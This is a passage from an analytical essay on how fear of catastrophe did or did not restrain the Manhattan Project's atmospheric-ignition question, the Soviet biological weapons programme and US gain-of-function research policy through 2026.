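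Their summary describes a chain reaction in air as "impossible", but the report ends more cautiously. They allowed a "distant probability" that some more complicated kind of burning could sustain itself. In the last paragraph they concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" the nitrogen reaction to spread, but called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

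That work came in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure these reactions. Alexander Zucker, a young physicist who used it, later said that for security reasons nobody told his group directly why the data mattered. The physicists found that nitrogen fuses less readily than Teller and his co-authors had assumed. Wiescher and Langanke also note that a real explosion heats the air to only a few million degrees, tens of thousands of times lower than the temperature at which the safety margin was smallest.

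According to Wiescher and Langanke, the fear lasted throughout the weapons-testing programme because bigger bombs and underwater tests reduced the estimated safety margin. Scientists even considered whether oxygen in seawater might fuse. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever, without igniting the air or the sea. When the question came up again in the 1970s, Roger Batzel, who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, wrote that ignition was "completely impossible" even for bombs of unrealistically high yield.

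### Compton's three in a million

The best-known number in this story comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, not from LA-602. In 1959 she published an article about Compton in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. As Inside Science quotes her, Compton told her that he would not have gone on if the calculated chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than "approximately three in one million". She wrote that the calculated figure was slightly less, so the project continued.

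Later writers have changed the number. Horgan gives "one in three million", a risk about nine times smaller. *Forestalling Atmospheric Ignition*, also citing Buck, describes Compton as ready to stop if there were "even the slightest chance", a threshold that no calculation with any uncertainty could meet. Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, copied the figure correctly in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975 but presented it as a real risk that the physicists had accepted. Bethe wrote an angry reply.

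In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent looked for the source of the number. He found nothing in LA-602 that resembles a probability or from which anyone could derive one. But as far as he knew, Compton never corrected Buck. Kent infers that Compton did say it, because a scientist whom a newspaper had wrongly accused of gambling with humanity would surely have objected. Compton lived only three more years, but he had time to write a correction.

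In the 1970s Bethe held that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, but in 2000 he told Kent, through a colleague, that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Ball notes that many of the quotations in Buck's article match Compton's memoir almost word for word, and wonders how much of the interview took place at all. Compton probably did say something like it, but it is very unlikely that anyone ever calculated such a figure. It is therefore evidence only of how much risk he thought acceptable, not of the actual risk.

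On that reading, Compton's limit was very loose. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to an average of about 7,000 deaths. That figure leaves out everyone who would never have been born, though it may look tolerable in a war that killed tens of millions. Kent compared such risks with radiation safety rules and concluded that consistency would require a limit of about one in a million billion per year, even giving no weight to future generations.

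Compton also told Buck that he would prefer Nazi rule to the risk of ending mankind. Taken literally, that rules out any risk, but the threshold allows a small one. The two are consistent only if he meant that he would accept a tiny risk of extinction to avoid a Nazi victory, but not a larger one. So he saw extinction as a different kind of loss from defeat in war, and he was willing to name a level of risk at which his fear of the bomb would outweigh his fear of a rival, which not everyone who invokes a rival will do.

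Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the test. If the danger of a Nazi bomb made a small risk acceptable, the acceptable risk should have fallen when that danger disappeared. There is no sign that anyone reconsidered the question. Most of the physicists thought it was settled by then, which best explains why.

### Hitler's glowing star

A similar fear seems to have reached the German leadership. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote in his 1970 memoir, *Inside the Third Reich*, that he asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a fission chain reaction could be controlled with certainty or might go on indefinitely, and that Heisenberg gave no final answer. According to Speer, Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of ruling a planet that might turn into a glowing star, and sometimes joked that scientists might one day set the globe on fire.

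Speer is a poor witness. He wrote decades later, after serving 20 years in prison for war crimes, and historians have shown that he misrepresented his part in the regime, especially what he knew about the murder of the Jews. This anecdote does little to excuse him, so he had less reason to invent it, but he may still have embellished it to make a better story. The worry he describes, that fission itself might not stop, is also cruder than Teller's question of whether the heat of a bomb could start fusion in the air.

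Even if Speer's account is accurate, fear did not stop the German bomb. Ball and Inside Science agree that Germany gave up on a bomb for practical reasons. Its physicists doubted that they could build one in time to affect the war, and the money went to rockets.

### How a good calculation goes wrong

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were right about the atmosphere, but equally able physicists using similar methods were wrong about other things. Bethe told Horgan that in the summer of 1942 the Berkeley group thought a fission bomb might ignite liquid deuterium very easily, and found out later that it was very difficult. That error was harmless because it made fusion look easier than it is. Wiescher and Langanke also point to a reaction that the three men had not considered in LA-602. Neutrons from a nuclear explosion turn some of the nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon. This did not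 set the air on fire, but by the 1960s weapons tests had doubled the share of this carbon in the atmosphere.

Leaving out a reaction did much more damage on 1 March 1954, when the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The designers of the test, called Castle Bravo, expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. They knew that neutrons would turn the lithium-6 in the fuel into tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily. They treated lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium, as nearly inert. But the fastest neutrons split lithium-7 as well, and the large amount of extra tritium made the explosion much bigger. Fallout came down on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, whose radio operator died that September.

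The Bravo team made a mistake about which reactions mattered, and checking their arithmetic more carefully would not have found it. They had calculated carefully, with the results of earlier tests, better data than anyone had in 1945, and strong reasons to get the yield right.

Bravo's yield was two and a half times the forecast. If Konopinski and his colleagues had underestimated the energy gained from fusion by the same proportion, their lowest safety factor of 1.6 would have dropped below 1. But the comparison is too harsh on them, because Bravo's designers had to predict a quantity, so any reaction they missed would make the prediction wrong. LA-602 only had to show that one quantity would always be smaller than another. Konopinski and his colleagues deliberately overstated the dangerous one, and the margin was thin only at temperatures no bomb could reach. This kind of argument is much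 sturdier, and it resembles the safety cases that engineers write and AI developers have begun to adopt. It could still fail because of a process nobody thought of, as they conceded near the end of the report.

### Did anyone hold back?

Nobody on the Manhattan Project held back because of the fear of igniting the atmosphere. Checking the risk took a train journey and some weeks or months of a few theorists' time. Stopping was never cheaper than in the summer of 1942, because the United States spent more than a hundred times as much in the last three years of its programme as in the previous three, according to Ord (2022) in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. Waiting for measurements would have cost little money, but the physicists thought it would lose them time in a race.

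Calculating was still the right thing to do, and some people think it was enough. The essay *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* praises the physicists for taking a wild idea seriously, working through it and reviewing the result together instead of hoping for the best. It also notes the objection, made by Toby Ord and others, that the test was reckless because the calculations could have contained a mistake. Both positions are defensible. Bethe had very good grounds for his confidence, and he was right. But nobody outside the project had checked the work, and a mistake could have killed everyone.

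The same people raised the fear and dismissed it. Teller asked the question, chose the person who would recheck it and co-wrote the report that answered it, while hoping to build a much larger bomb. But he had also been the one willing to voice the worry, so bias is not the obvious explanation for his conduct. Kent recommends agreeing on an acceptable risk well before an experiment and involving experts who have no stake in it. Compton came close to doing the first, if Buck quoted him correctly. No one tried to do the second, which wartime secrecy would have made very difficult.

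Bethe told Horgan that Compton saw neither Bethe's calculations nor Konopinski's better ones, and that this was why the matter was still "spooking in his mind" years later. If Bethe was right, the only person reported to have set a limit never checked whether the project had met it. By July 1945 Groves decided the date of the test, and he could not have been bound by a limit that existed only in Compton's mind.

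Very few other people had any say. By Ord's estimate, the project employed about one in every thousand Americans at its peak, but almost none of them can have known that the question had come up. LA-602 stayed secret until the 1970s, and the public heard little about the fear before Buck's article, published 14 years after the test.

Compton's conduct over another danger suggests that the war was not the only reason for this silence. In 1942 he approved Fermi's plan to build the first reactor at the University of Chicago, in the middle of the city, although he knew what a runaway reaction there would mean. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), a legal study of how institutions handle dangerous experiments, he chose not to tell the university's president, Robert Hutchins. Compton explained that he should not ask a lawyer to judge a question of nuclear physics, but he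 later admitted that Hutchins, thinking of the university's welfare, would have had to say no.

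## The case that fear speeds developers up: Soviet biological weapons after the 1972 treaty

The danger of a technology can make some developers hesitate, but those who fear a rival may see it as a reason to have the technology first. The more harm a weapon could do, the worse it would be to face an opponent who alone had it. Compton named a risk at which he would have given up the atomic bomb, but nobody has found any sign that the planners of the second Soviet biological weapons programme set themselves a limit.

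They were making their case at about the time Pollack telephoned Berg. Some time between 1969 and 1971, the Soviet leadership decided to build a large new weapons programme based on genetic engineering, while its diplomats moved towards signing a treaty that would ban it. Ken Alibek was second in command of the programme's largest branch before he defected to the United States. In his memoir, *Biohazard*, he calls it ironic that the work began with Moscow's endorsement of the Biological Weapons Convention.

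Most of what outsiders know comes from people like him. The US-based scholars Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas interviewed about a dozen former Soviet weapons scientists for their 2012 history. But Zilinskas (2016) points out in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that none of these scientists had a high enough clearance to know how the leaders reached their decision. His account of the decision is therefore partly a reconstruction.

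### A programme that began without a rival

The Red Army started its biological weapons programme in 1928. Germany was not an enemy then, and no other country had such a programme, according to Leitenberg's 2014 testimony to the US House of Representatives, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. Fear of a rival therefore cannot explain how the work began. The army more likely began it because it knew what epidemics could do, since disease had caused more Russian casualties than weapons had in three successive wars.

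The Soviet Union later faced real rivals. In 1945 Soviet troops overran the headquarters of the Japanese army's biological warfare unit in Manchuria and learned that Japanese detachments had contaminated water on the Soviet border. Soviet officials also found out about the joint programme of the United States, Britain and Canada. After the war, Theodor Rosebury, a scientist in the American programme, published an article and a book on biological warfare. Some of the Soviet scientists interviewed thought these publications had done more than anything else to persuade their government to expand its programme in the 1950s, an effect Rosebury had not anticipated.

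The best written evidence of Soviet fear dates from August 1967. Raymond Garthoff, a former American intelligence analyst, found an index entry for a top-secret decree in which party and government leaders reviewed the evidence of an American biological weapons programme and called for matching Soviet preparations. He could not obtain the decree itself. The United States did have such a programme in 1967, so the fear was well founded then.

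Even so, the Soviet programme was so unproductive that military commands considered closing it, according to Igor Domaradskij, who later worked in it. Most senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made biological ones unnecessary, and Soviet biology was weak. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko had used doctored crop data to win over Stalin, and his followers kept genetics out of Soviet science until 1964. Most Soviet microbiologists still did not understand molecular biology in the early 1970s.

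### The chemist and the general

Yuri Ovchinnikov was a chemist who became a full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in his mid-thirties. By the early 1970s he was one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. He knew how quickly Western molecular biology was advancing and feared that the Soviet Union would soon be too far behind to catch up. That fear had little to do with weapons, but Zilinskas thinks Ovchinnikov decided that the fastest way to get money was to argue that the American military would probably use genetic engineering to make new pathogens. Ovchinnikov reportedly said that the party would never pay for ten new medicines, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas does not vouch for the quotation, but nearly all the scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed considered Ovchinnikov the most influential advocate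 of the new programme.

According to Vladimir Pasechnik, the first scientist to defect from the programme, Ovchinnikov made his argument in a memorandum to the party's Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971. Ovchinnikov reportedly modelled it on a physicist's successful appeal to Stalin for nuclear weapons. Pasechnik had not read the memorandum and relied on what friends in the Academy told him. Leitenberg dates it to 1971 in lecture slides published by CISSM, his research centre at the University of Maryland. He lists Baev, Scriabin and Zhdanov as co-authors and calls the motive "parochial", because the scientists were competing for molecular genetics funding.

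In the late 1960s, General Yefim Smirnov, a physician who had run the General Staff's biological weapons work since the 1950s, had to defend his directorate against colleagues who thought this work was useless. President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in November 1969 weakened his position further. It removed his programme's main rival, and the Americans partly justified it by saying that the weapons had little military value, as Smirnov's critics also thought.

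Zilinskas believes Smirnov probably replied that the Americans were lying and had moved the work to private companies and universities. This was very hard to disprove, because an empty army laboratory could mean either that the work had stopped or that it had moved. American publications also helped his case. In 1970 the lead article in a US Army journal for senior officers discussed weapons that would harm only certain ethnic groups. In the Soviet Union, an article like that would almost always have had official approval, and Soviet officers probably assumed the same was true of the American one.

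### A Politburo that did not ask

Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, disliked thinking about war. Andrian Danilevich, a senior General Staff officer, recalled that Brezhnev would tremble when an exercise required him to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Brezhnev left military decisions to his defence minister. According to a former analyst at the Academy of Sciences, the military also defined the threats it had to meet, and the Politburo did not seriously challenge it. Military intelligence often gave the General Staff inflated figures for American strength, which helped generals get money for the projects they wanted.

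In this system, the people who wanted a weapon also judged whether the country needed it. Secrecy left even fewer people to object, because only a handful of General Staff officers knew the biological programme existed. Zilinskas concludes that the Politburo in effect delegated the decision to the Ministry of Defence, and that Ovchinnikov's influence with Brezhnev made this easier. Once officials knew the leader favoured something, they would say "there is an opinion" and carry it out without question.

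A top-secret edict of 1971 gave high priority to military biotechnology and ordered the creation of an organisation, Biopreparat, to run much of the work. (Leitenberg dates the Central Committee's approval to the end of 1971, while other accounts date Brezhnev's decree to 1973.) The General Staff abolished Smirnov's old directorate and created a new one, which he led until retiring in 1985.

### A treaty without inspectors

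Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1969. Its draft banned research on them and provided for on-site inspections. The Soviet Union opposed the proposal until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. According to Leitenberg, the two governments removed the research ban and the inspections. When the Soviet Union ratified the treaty in 1975, it declared that it had no biological weapons.

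Without inspections, the Soviet government could sign the treaty and break it with little risk of getting caught. Zilinskas lists the high probability of keeping the programme secret among six factors behind the decision to build it. Inspections would also have let the Soviets check the claim that the work had moved to American companies and universities. Without them, Ovchinnikov and Smirnov could keep using that claim to argue for the programme.

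### Did they believe in a secret American programme?

Soviet officials behaved as if they did not believe Nixon. In August 1972 Boris Petrovsky, the health minister, led a delegation to former US Army laboratories that were becoming a cancer research centre, and complained that the visit was superficial. But the 1971 edict predated the visit, so his complaint cannot show why the edict was issued.

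The KGB, the Soviet security service, also told weapons scientists that the United States was developing biological weapons and the Soviet Union had to do the same. All the former scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had had to attend briefings where officers made this claim. Some listeners found the briefings a crude appeal to patriotism, and according to Leitenberg's CISSM slides, the officers never presented any evidence. Biopreparat scientists said that nobody had told them about the treaty, and when *Pravda* reported that it had come into force, the newspaper left out the articles that contained the ban. The briefings are good evidence of what officials wanted scientists to believe. Fear of the Americans gave people a reason to do work they might otherwise have questioned.

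Several facts suggest that Soviet leaders knew the American programme had ended. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have seen reports of its closure, although they may not have passed them on. Soviet intelligence apparently never identified a place in the United States where the supposed work was going on. A frightened state would also normally want its enemy to know that it could strike back, but the Soviet Union kept its new weapons secret, so they could not deter anyone who did not know about them.

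The Soviet biological weapons may not even have been able to reach the United States. Leitenberg found only weapons for aircraft that could reach no part of the country except Alaska, and concluded that the targets must have been Europe and China.

The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview* describes plans to use the weapons against American cities alongside nuclear weapons. Many of the former scientists thought the target was China, whose troops had fought Soviet forces along the border in 1969. If Leitenberg is right about the weapons' range, building them was a strange way to respond to an American threat.

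Brezhnev may have been pursuing an advantage. He reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that communists had to "string along with the capitalists for a while" and keep up large military programmes until they could gain the upper hand in the 1980s. Once the United States had given up its programme, a secret Soviet one would have no competitor, and Leitenberg lists this opportunity among the possible reasons for the decision.

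### The American disinformation

From about 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American work on chemical and biological weapons. After November 1969 they also used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing its biological programme. According to Leitenberg, the National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year. It therefore ran through most of the period in which Soviet leaders were making their decision.

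Leitenberg calls the operation "incomprehensibly foolish" but concludes that it did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. He interviewed former Politburo staff, foreign ministry officials and senior managers of the weapons programme, and none of them had heard of it. It also does not appear in the Central Committee papers he has seen, or in any account of the 1971 memorandum. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of his book with Zilinskas, describes the operation as a "horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the American programme had never ended.

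Both positions can be true, because false reports can strengthen a belief without changing a decision. But Leitenberg's evidence doesn't fully support his conclusion. The Central Committee papers date from 1986 to 1992, at least 15 years after the decision, and a double agent's reports would have gone to a few intelligence officers whose files nobody outside Russia can read. A better reason to think the operation made little difference is that Ovchinnikov and Smirnov already had strong motives for promoting the programme and could make their claim without it. The operation could still have mattered to a general who doubted them.

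Russia has kept all documents from the time of the decision classified, including the Ministry of Defence's, and has made it a crime to disclose information about the old programme. Some American intelligence reports on it also remain secret. Leitenberg and Zilinskas say they could not determine why the Soviet Union wanted these weapons or whom it meant to attack.

The available evidence suggests that fear of a rival served more as an argument that persuaded officials than as the original motive. The clearest sign of sincere fear, the 1967 decree, dates from before the American renunciation. The two men who did most to promote the new programme both stood to gain from it, since one would receive research money and the other would see his life's work survive. Many of the officials they persuaded may have been afraid. This still supports the view that fear speeds developers up, but the people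 who raise an alarm need not believe it themselves if their audience cannot check it.

### What the hurry produced

The new programme became the largest biological weapons programme any country has run. NTI gives estimates of about 65,000 employees, more than half of them in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. As cover, its institutes told the public that they did civilian work, and told staff with some clearance that they were working on defence against biological weapons. At one institute with 4,200 employees, only 30 had clearance to know the real purpose. Domaradskij thought even a beginner could have guessed it.

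The military gained less than the size of the programme suggests. According to Leitenberg's CISSM slides, the Ministry of Defence was unenthusiastic about the decision and partly kept to its older methods. Genetically modified agents were ready by 1990, but the stockpiles still contained only unmodified ones. Soviet biologists gained more, as five institutes of the Academy of Sciences took part in the programme with financial support that the present director of Ovchinnikov's old institute calls strong. In 1974 the government also issued a second edict, to develop civilian biotechnology.

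One of the memorandum's reported authors seems to have led the Soviet delegation at the Asilomar conference in February 1975. A photograph from the conference, in the collection of the National Library of Medicine, shows the head of the delegation, A. A. Bayov. He is almost certainly Aleksandr Baev, a colleague of Ovchinnikov's at the Academy, whose name has more than one English spelling. If Leitenberg's list of authors is correct, Baev had urged his government four years before the conference to use genetics for weapons.

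That does not show that Baev worked on weapons himself. In his account of those years, he recalled his excitement at American genetics and at the news that Congress had set aside $10 million for it, so he may simply have wanted money for laboratories, as Ovchinnikov did. The organisers had kept weapons off the agenda, so nobody at the conference had an occasion to ask him about them.

### Accidents that moved the work

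Soviet officials also feared accidents. In 1937 Abram Berlin, the deputy director of the army's biological institute near Moscow, unknowingly infected himself with plague while working on a vaccine. He travelled to Moscow to report on his progress and infected two other people, and all three died. Kremlin officials decided that the institute had endangered the city and moved it to an island in a lake about 350 kilometres away.

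In the early 1970s, around the time the Soviet Union decided to expand its programme, smallpox virus escaped from an open-air test on an island in the Aral Sea and infected a scientist on a passing research ship. The disease spread in the ship's home port and killed several people. Soviet health authorities kept the outbreak secret.

The worst known accident happened in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and drifted over part of the city and nearby villages. At least 66 people died. Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak* recounts that the authorities blamed contaminated meat and seized doctors' records. The government closed the plant and moved production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The programme's managers also worked on safety. Leitenberg lists safety requirements among the aims of one of its main projects.

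After the accidents of 1937 and 1979, fear led the Soviet Union to move the work but not to stop it. An isolated site was safer for Moscow and easier to hide. The people most at risk did not know about the danger, so they could not protest as the residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had, and the scientists who did know could not publish a letter. The treaty had been in force since 1975, and the government could not admit what had happened at Sverdlovsk without admitting that it had broken it, so secrecy kept the accident from becoming an argument against the programme.

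American diplomats asked Soviet officials about Sverdlovsk several times, and the officials replied that such questions were harming the treaty and détente, the easing of tension between the two countries. The meat story lasted until 1992, when Russia let in a team led by Matthew Meselson, a biologist who had helped persuade Nixon's government to give up biological weapons. The team concluded that the spores had come from the military plant.

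### Defectors and failed inspections

Fear that inspections would expose the biological programme did more than the accidents to make Soviet leaders cut it back. In November 1986 the Politburo discussed the programme because it expected a planned chemical weapons treaty to bring foreign inspectors to Soviet sites. It set a timetable for destroying the stockpiles, but the Ministry of Defence and Biopreparat kept obtaining extensions. Advanced research continued, so the cutback at most narrowed the work.

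Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 (in March according to Zilinskas, in October according to Leitenberg). He told British and American officials about a programme far larger than they had suspected. The following spring the two governments privately demanded that the Soviet Union end it. When Alibek brought the proposed reply to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, Karpov told him that "none of what is written here is true".

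Western leaders and diplomats pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister about the biological weapons programme as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Politburo papers prove that Gorbachev knew about the programme, but he repeatedly denied it. Leitenberg attributes Gorbachev's failure to close it partly to his political weakness, since the Soviet Union was breaking up and military officials were lying to him too. The United States and Britain also avoided a public confrontation because they did not want to weaken him further.

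The two sides began visiting each other's sites in 1991. Soviet officials denied doing any weapons work at their own facilities and, after seeing American ones, accused the United States of continuing to develop weapons. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of the new Russian state, admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, and ordered an end to the programme. Alibek defected that autumn. In September Russia, Britain and the United States signed an agreement promising access to the Russian military's biological sites.

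Visits to some civilian sites followed and, according to Leitenberg, confirmed British and American suspicions. But Russia never opened the military sites. Its negotiators insisted on settling detailed rules and definitions first and demanded access to American military medical laboratories overseas, and the talks ended in 1996. Yeltsin had promised to dismiss the officials who had run the programme but left them in place, and NTI reports that many of them took charge of Russia's biological defence work and of the commission overseeing disarmament. The three main military laboratories were still closed to foreign inspectors when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

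### Verification in 2026

The treaty still has no inspections, partly because a weapons laboratory may look ordinary from outside and use much the same equipment as a vaccine maker. Governments studied possible verification measures from 1991 to 1994 and then spent six years negotiating an agreement, which the United States rejected in 2001. Leitenberg, a harsh critic of Soviet cheating, blames that decision for destroying the chance of verification.

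In 2022 the treaty's members set up a working group on seven topics, including compliance and verification. Its ninth session, in August 2026, ended with only a brief procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes progress on a system for reviewing new science but deep disagreement over controls on transfers of biological materials and technology. The group has five negotiating days left to finish its recommendations, due in December, for a review conference in 2027.

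## The case that funders and governments do the restraining: gain-of-function research

Fear among the people who build a technology may matter less than fear among the people who fund them. On this view, worried scientists write letters and sometimes stop for a while, but a limit holds only once a funder or a government shares the worry and can withhold money or permission. The Soviet weapons programme fits this view, because the state that funded the work wanted the weapons, and after its worst accidents it moved the laboratories and continued.

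Gain-of-function research is the strongest case for the view that funders and governments do the restraining, because most of the people who feared the research were not the ones doing it. Virologists who studied how a flu virus might become more dangerous generally thought the work was useful and safe enough. Many epidemiologists and biosecurity specialists, and later some politicians, disagreed. The research has been restricted four times since 2012, and the scientists imposed only the first restriction themselves.

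| Limit | Who imposed it | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu researchers' halt | The researchers | From January 2012, for about a year | The researchers declared it over |
| Funding pause | US government | October 2014 to 2017 | A review framework replaced it |
| Suspension of flagged projects | White House and NIH | From 2025, still in force in late November 2026 | Due to end once agencies issue guidance and set up a review body |
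| Ban on federal funding | White House | From July 2026 | No end date, but officials must review it at least every four years |

### A halt to calm the public

The quarrel began with two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin. Both wanted to know whether bird flu could become able to spread between mammals, because the answer would help health officials judge the danger of a pandemic. In late 2011 the American government's biosecurity advisers, worried that someone could misuse the results, asked two journals to leave out the details. In January 2012 leading flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop this kind of work for 60 days, and they later extended the halt to about a year.

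As in 1974, scientists agreed among themselves to stop. The 1974 signatories had warned of a danger they took seriously themselves, whereas the flu researchers wrote about the public's fear that a virus might escape. They said that scientists needed to explain the benefits of the work and their precautions better, and they wanted to give governments and international bodies time to discuss the research. A wish to protect the research therefore explains their decision at least as well as any worry of their own. Still, they paused the work for about six times as long as they had promised.

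In January 2013 the researchers announced that work could resume in countries that had settled their rules. They told colleagues in the United States, and those abroad with American funding, to wait until the US government had decided on its conditions. NIH had helped pay for Fouchier's experiments, so American rules could apply to his Dutch laboratory. Scientists had called the halt themselves, but for many of them it ended only when the funder was ready.

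### Outsiders ask, and Washington stops paying

In the summer of 2014, a mistake at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention put staff at risk of exposure to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. Neither incident involved gain-of-function research, but both embarrassed the US government and made it harder to claim that good laboratories do not make mistakes.

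That July, scientists and public health specialists calling themselves the Cambridge Working Group met in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They wanted researchers to curtail experiments that created potential pandemic pathogens until someone had properly compared the risks with the benefits, and they suggested an updated version of Asilomar as a starting point. Many virologists resisted. Some formed a rival group, Scientists for Science, which held that such work could be done safely. The two sides also disagreed about how likely a pathogen was to escape from a lab.

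The scientists who asked for a halt in 1974, before Asilomar, had experiments of their own to put off. Most members of the Cambridge Working Group, by contrast, did not work on these viruses, so they were asking other people to stop. Virologists could answer that the critics had nothing to lose and did not understand the work, but the critics also had less reason to explain the danger away.

In October 2014 the government sided mostly with the critics and stopped new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. NIH later let some of the affected projects continue. The virologists had not agreed to the pause, but their agreement was not needed because most of them relied on public grants.

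The pause depended on officials deciding correctly which projects it covered. In mid-2016, while it was still in force, an NIH committee considered a proposal for coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes members discussing whether the project needed stricter scrutiny, then relying on assumptions and letting it proceed. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group and chose which emails to stress, so its verdict of "weak oversight" calls for some caution. Still, the committee consisted of scientists from the agency that funded the research, and they met informally and out of public view. A group like that might approve a project without enough scrutiny even if no one acted in bad faith.

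### A review that few projects reached

The pause lasted until 2017. The framework that replaced it let NIH fund such work again, but NIH's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), first had to review any proposal likely to produce a more dangerous potential pandemic pathogen. NIH decided which proposals to send on, and only a handful reached the review. Outsiders could not easily tell whether very little research was dangerous enough to qualify or NIH was sending on too few proposals.

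In 2022 HHS reconvened its biosecurity advisory board, and dissatisfaction with the rules became public. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say* reports the advisers' complaint and notes that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, also criticised a lack of accountability. The advisers did not oppose the research and, according to the article, held that having these technical abilities "creates a moral obligation" to explore what the abilities could do, though they described the benefits mostly as future possibilities.

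Wolinetz (2024), a former NIH official, defended the system in testimony to a Senate committee, calling American oversight of pathogen research arguably the most rigorous in the world and a model for other governments. She also said that officials had developed each policy in response to the threat they perceived at the time, after years of work and consultation. Her account supports the idea that governments act when they become afraid. It also suggests a weakness, since rules that take years to write tend to address an earlier threat.

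The next set of rules took as long. In 2024 the government published a policy that combined the existing rules on enhanced pathogens and on "dual use research of concern", meaning legitimate research that someone could use to cause harm. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

### An order in place of a policy

The White House stopped the 2024 policy one day before it was due to take effect. An executive order of 5 May 2025 gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The order also suspended federal funding for work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was in place.

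By 2025, two critics of gain-of-function research were running the agencies that paid for it. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, noted that both the NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had asserted that such research in Wuhan created the virus behind the COVID-19 pandemic. The origin of the virus remains in dispute. Critics in 2014 had to persuade the government to act, but these two could act on their belief without first proving it to virologists.

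NIH flagged some projects itself and made its grant holders look for others. The University of Maine told its researchers that the search had to include unfunded collaborations and finish by 30 June 2025. The projects that NIH and its grant holders identified then stopped. The US Department of Agriculture issued a notice to agricultural researchers on 20 June.

The replacement was due in early September 2025, but the government did not approve it until 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The administration wanted to be stricter than its predecessors and had halted the projects it feared most. In the meantime, the Congressional Research Service pointed out, it was unclear whether the older rules still governed work that the 2024 policy would have covered.

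### What the 2026 policy bars

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and for life sciences work involving "countries or entities of concern". Bhattacharya announced it in NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) as the first explicit prohibition of its kind. Earlier policies had paused, reviewed or set conditions on such work, while this one treats some experiments as not worth doing, whatever the precautions.

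Research must meet both parts of the definition. First, it must aim at, achieve or carry a "substantial risk" of one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more harmful, easier to spread or harder to treat. Creating mirror organisms, hypothetical life built from mirror-image molecules, also counts. Second, the result must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", for example a surge in hospital patients that overwhelms the health system.

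If it is unclear whether research meets the definition, a single independent body reviews it. The body has about 90 days to judge whether the experiment can go ahead without becoming the prohibited kind. In a declared emergency or for national security, officials can ask for a review within 30 days.

The body's members must have no conflicts of interest, and they include experts in law enforcement and ethics as well as biology. This should be better than having a committee of NIH scientists judge projects that NIH wants to fund, and it is close to what the physicist Adrian Kent recommended for experiments that might cause a catastrophe.

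But a project goes to the review body only if someone flags it. The scientist who wants to do the work makes the initial judgment and signs a statement about it, the university certifies it, and the funding agency checks it. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements that say a project raises no concern. These audits matter because Berg, Watson and Singer had all noticed in the 1970s that scientists tend to think their own experiments are safe. Limits imposed through funding still depend a good deal on scientists' judgment of their own work and their honesty about it.

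### Vague wording and harmless work

According to *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, even some scientists who want tighter rules fear that the vague wording will complicate matters. Their concern is justified, because a scientist has to decide whether a dangerous outcome is highly unlikely, which requires no review; has a "non-trivial likelihood", which requires one; or carries a "substantial risk", which rules out government funding. None of these phrases has a number attached. The definition of "significant negative societal consequences" begins with an event that has a "substantially negative outcome", which adds little precision.

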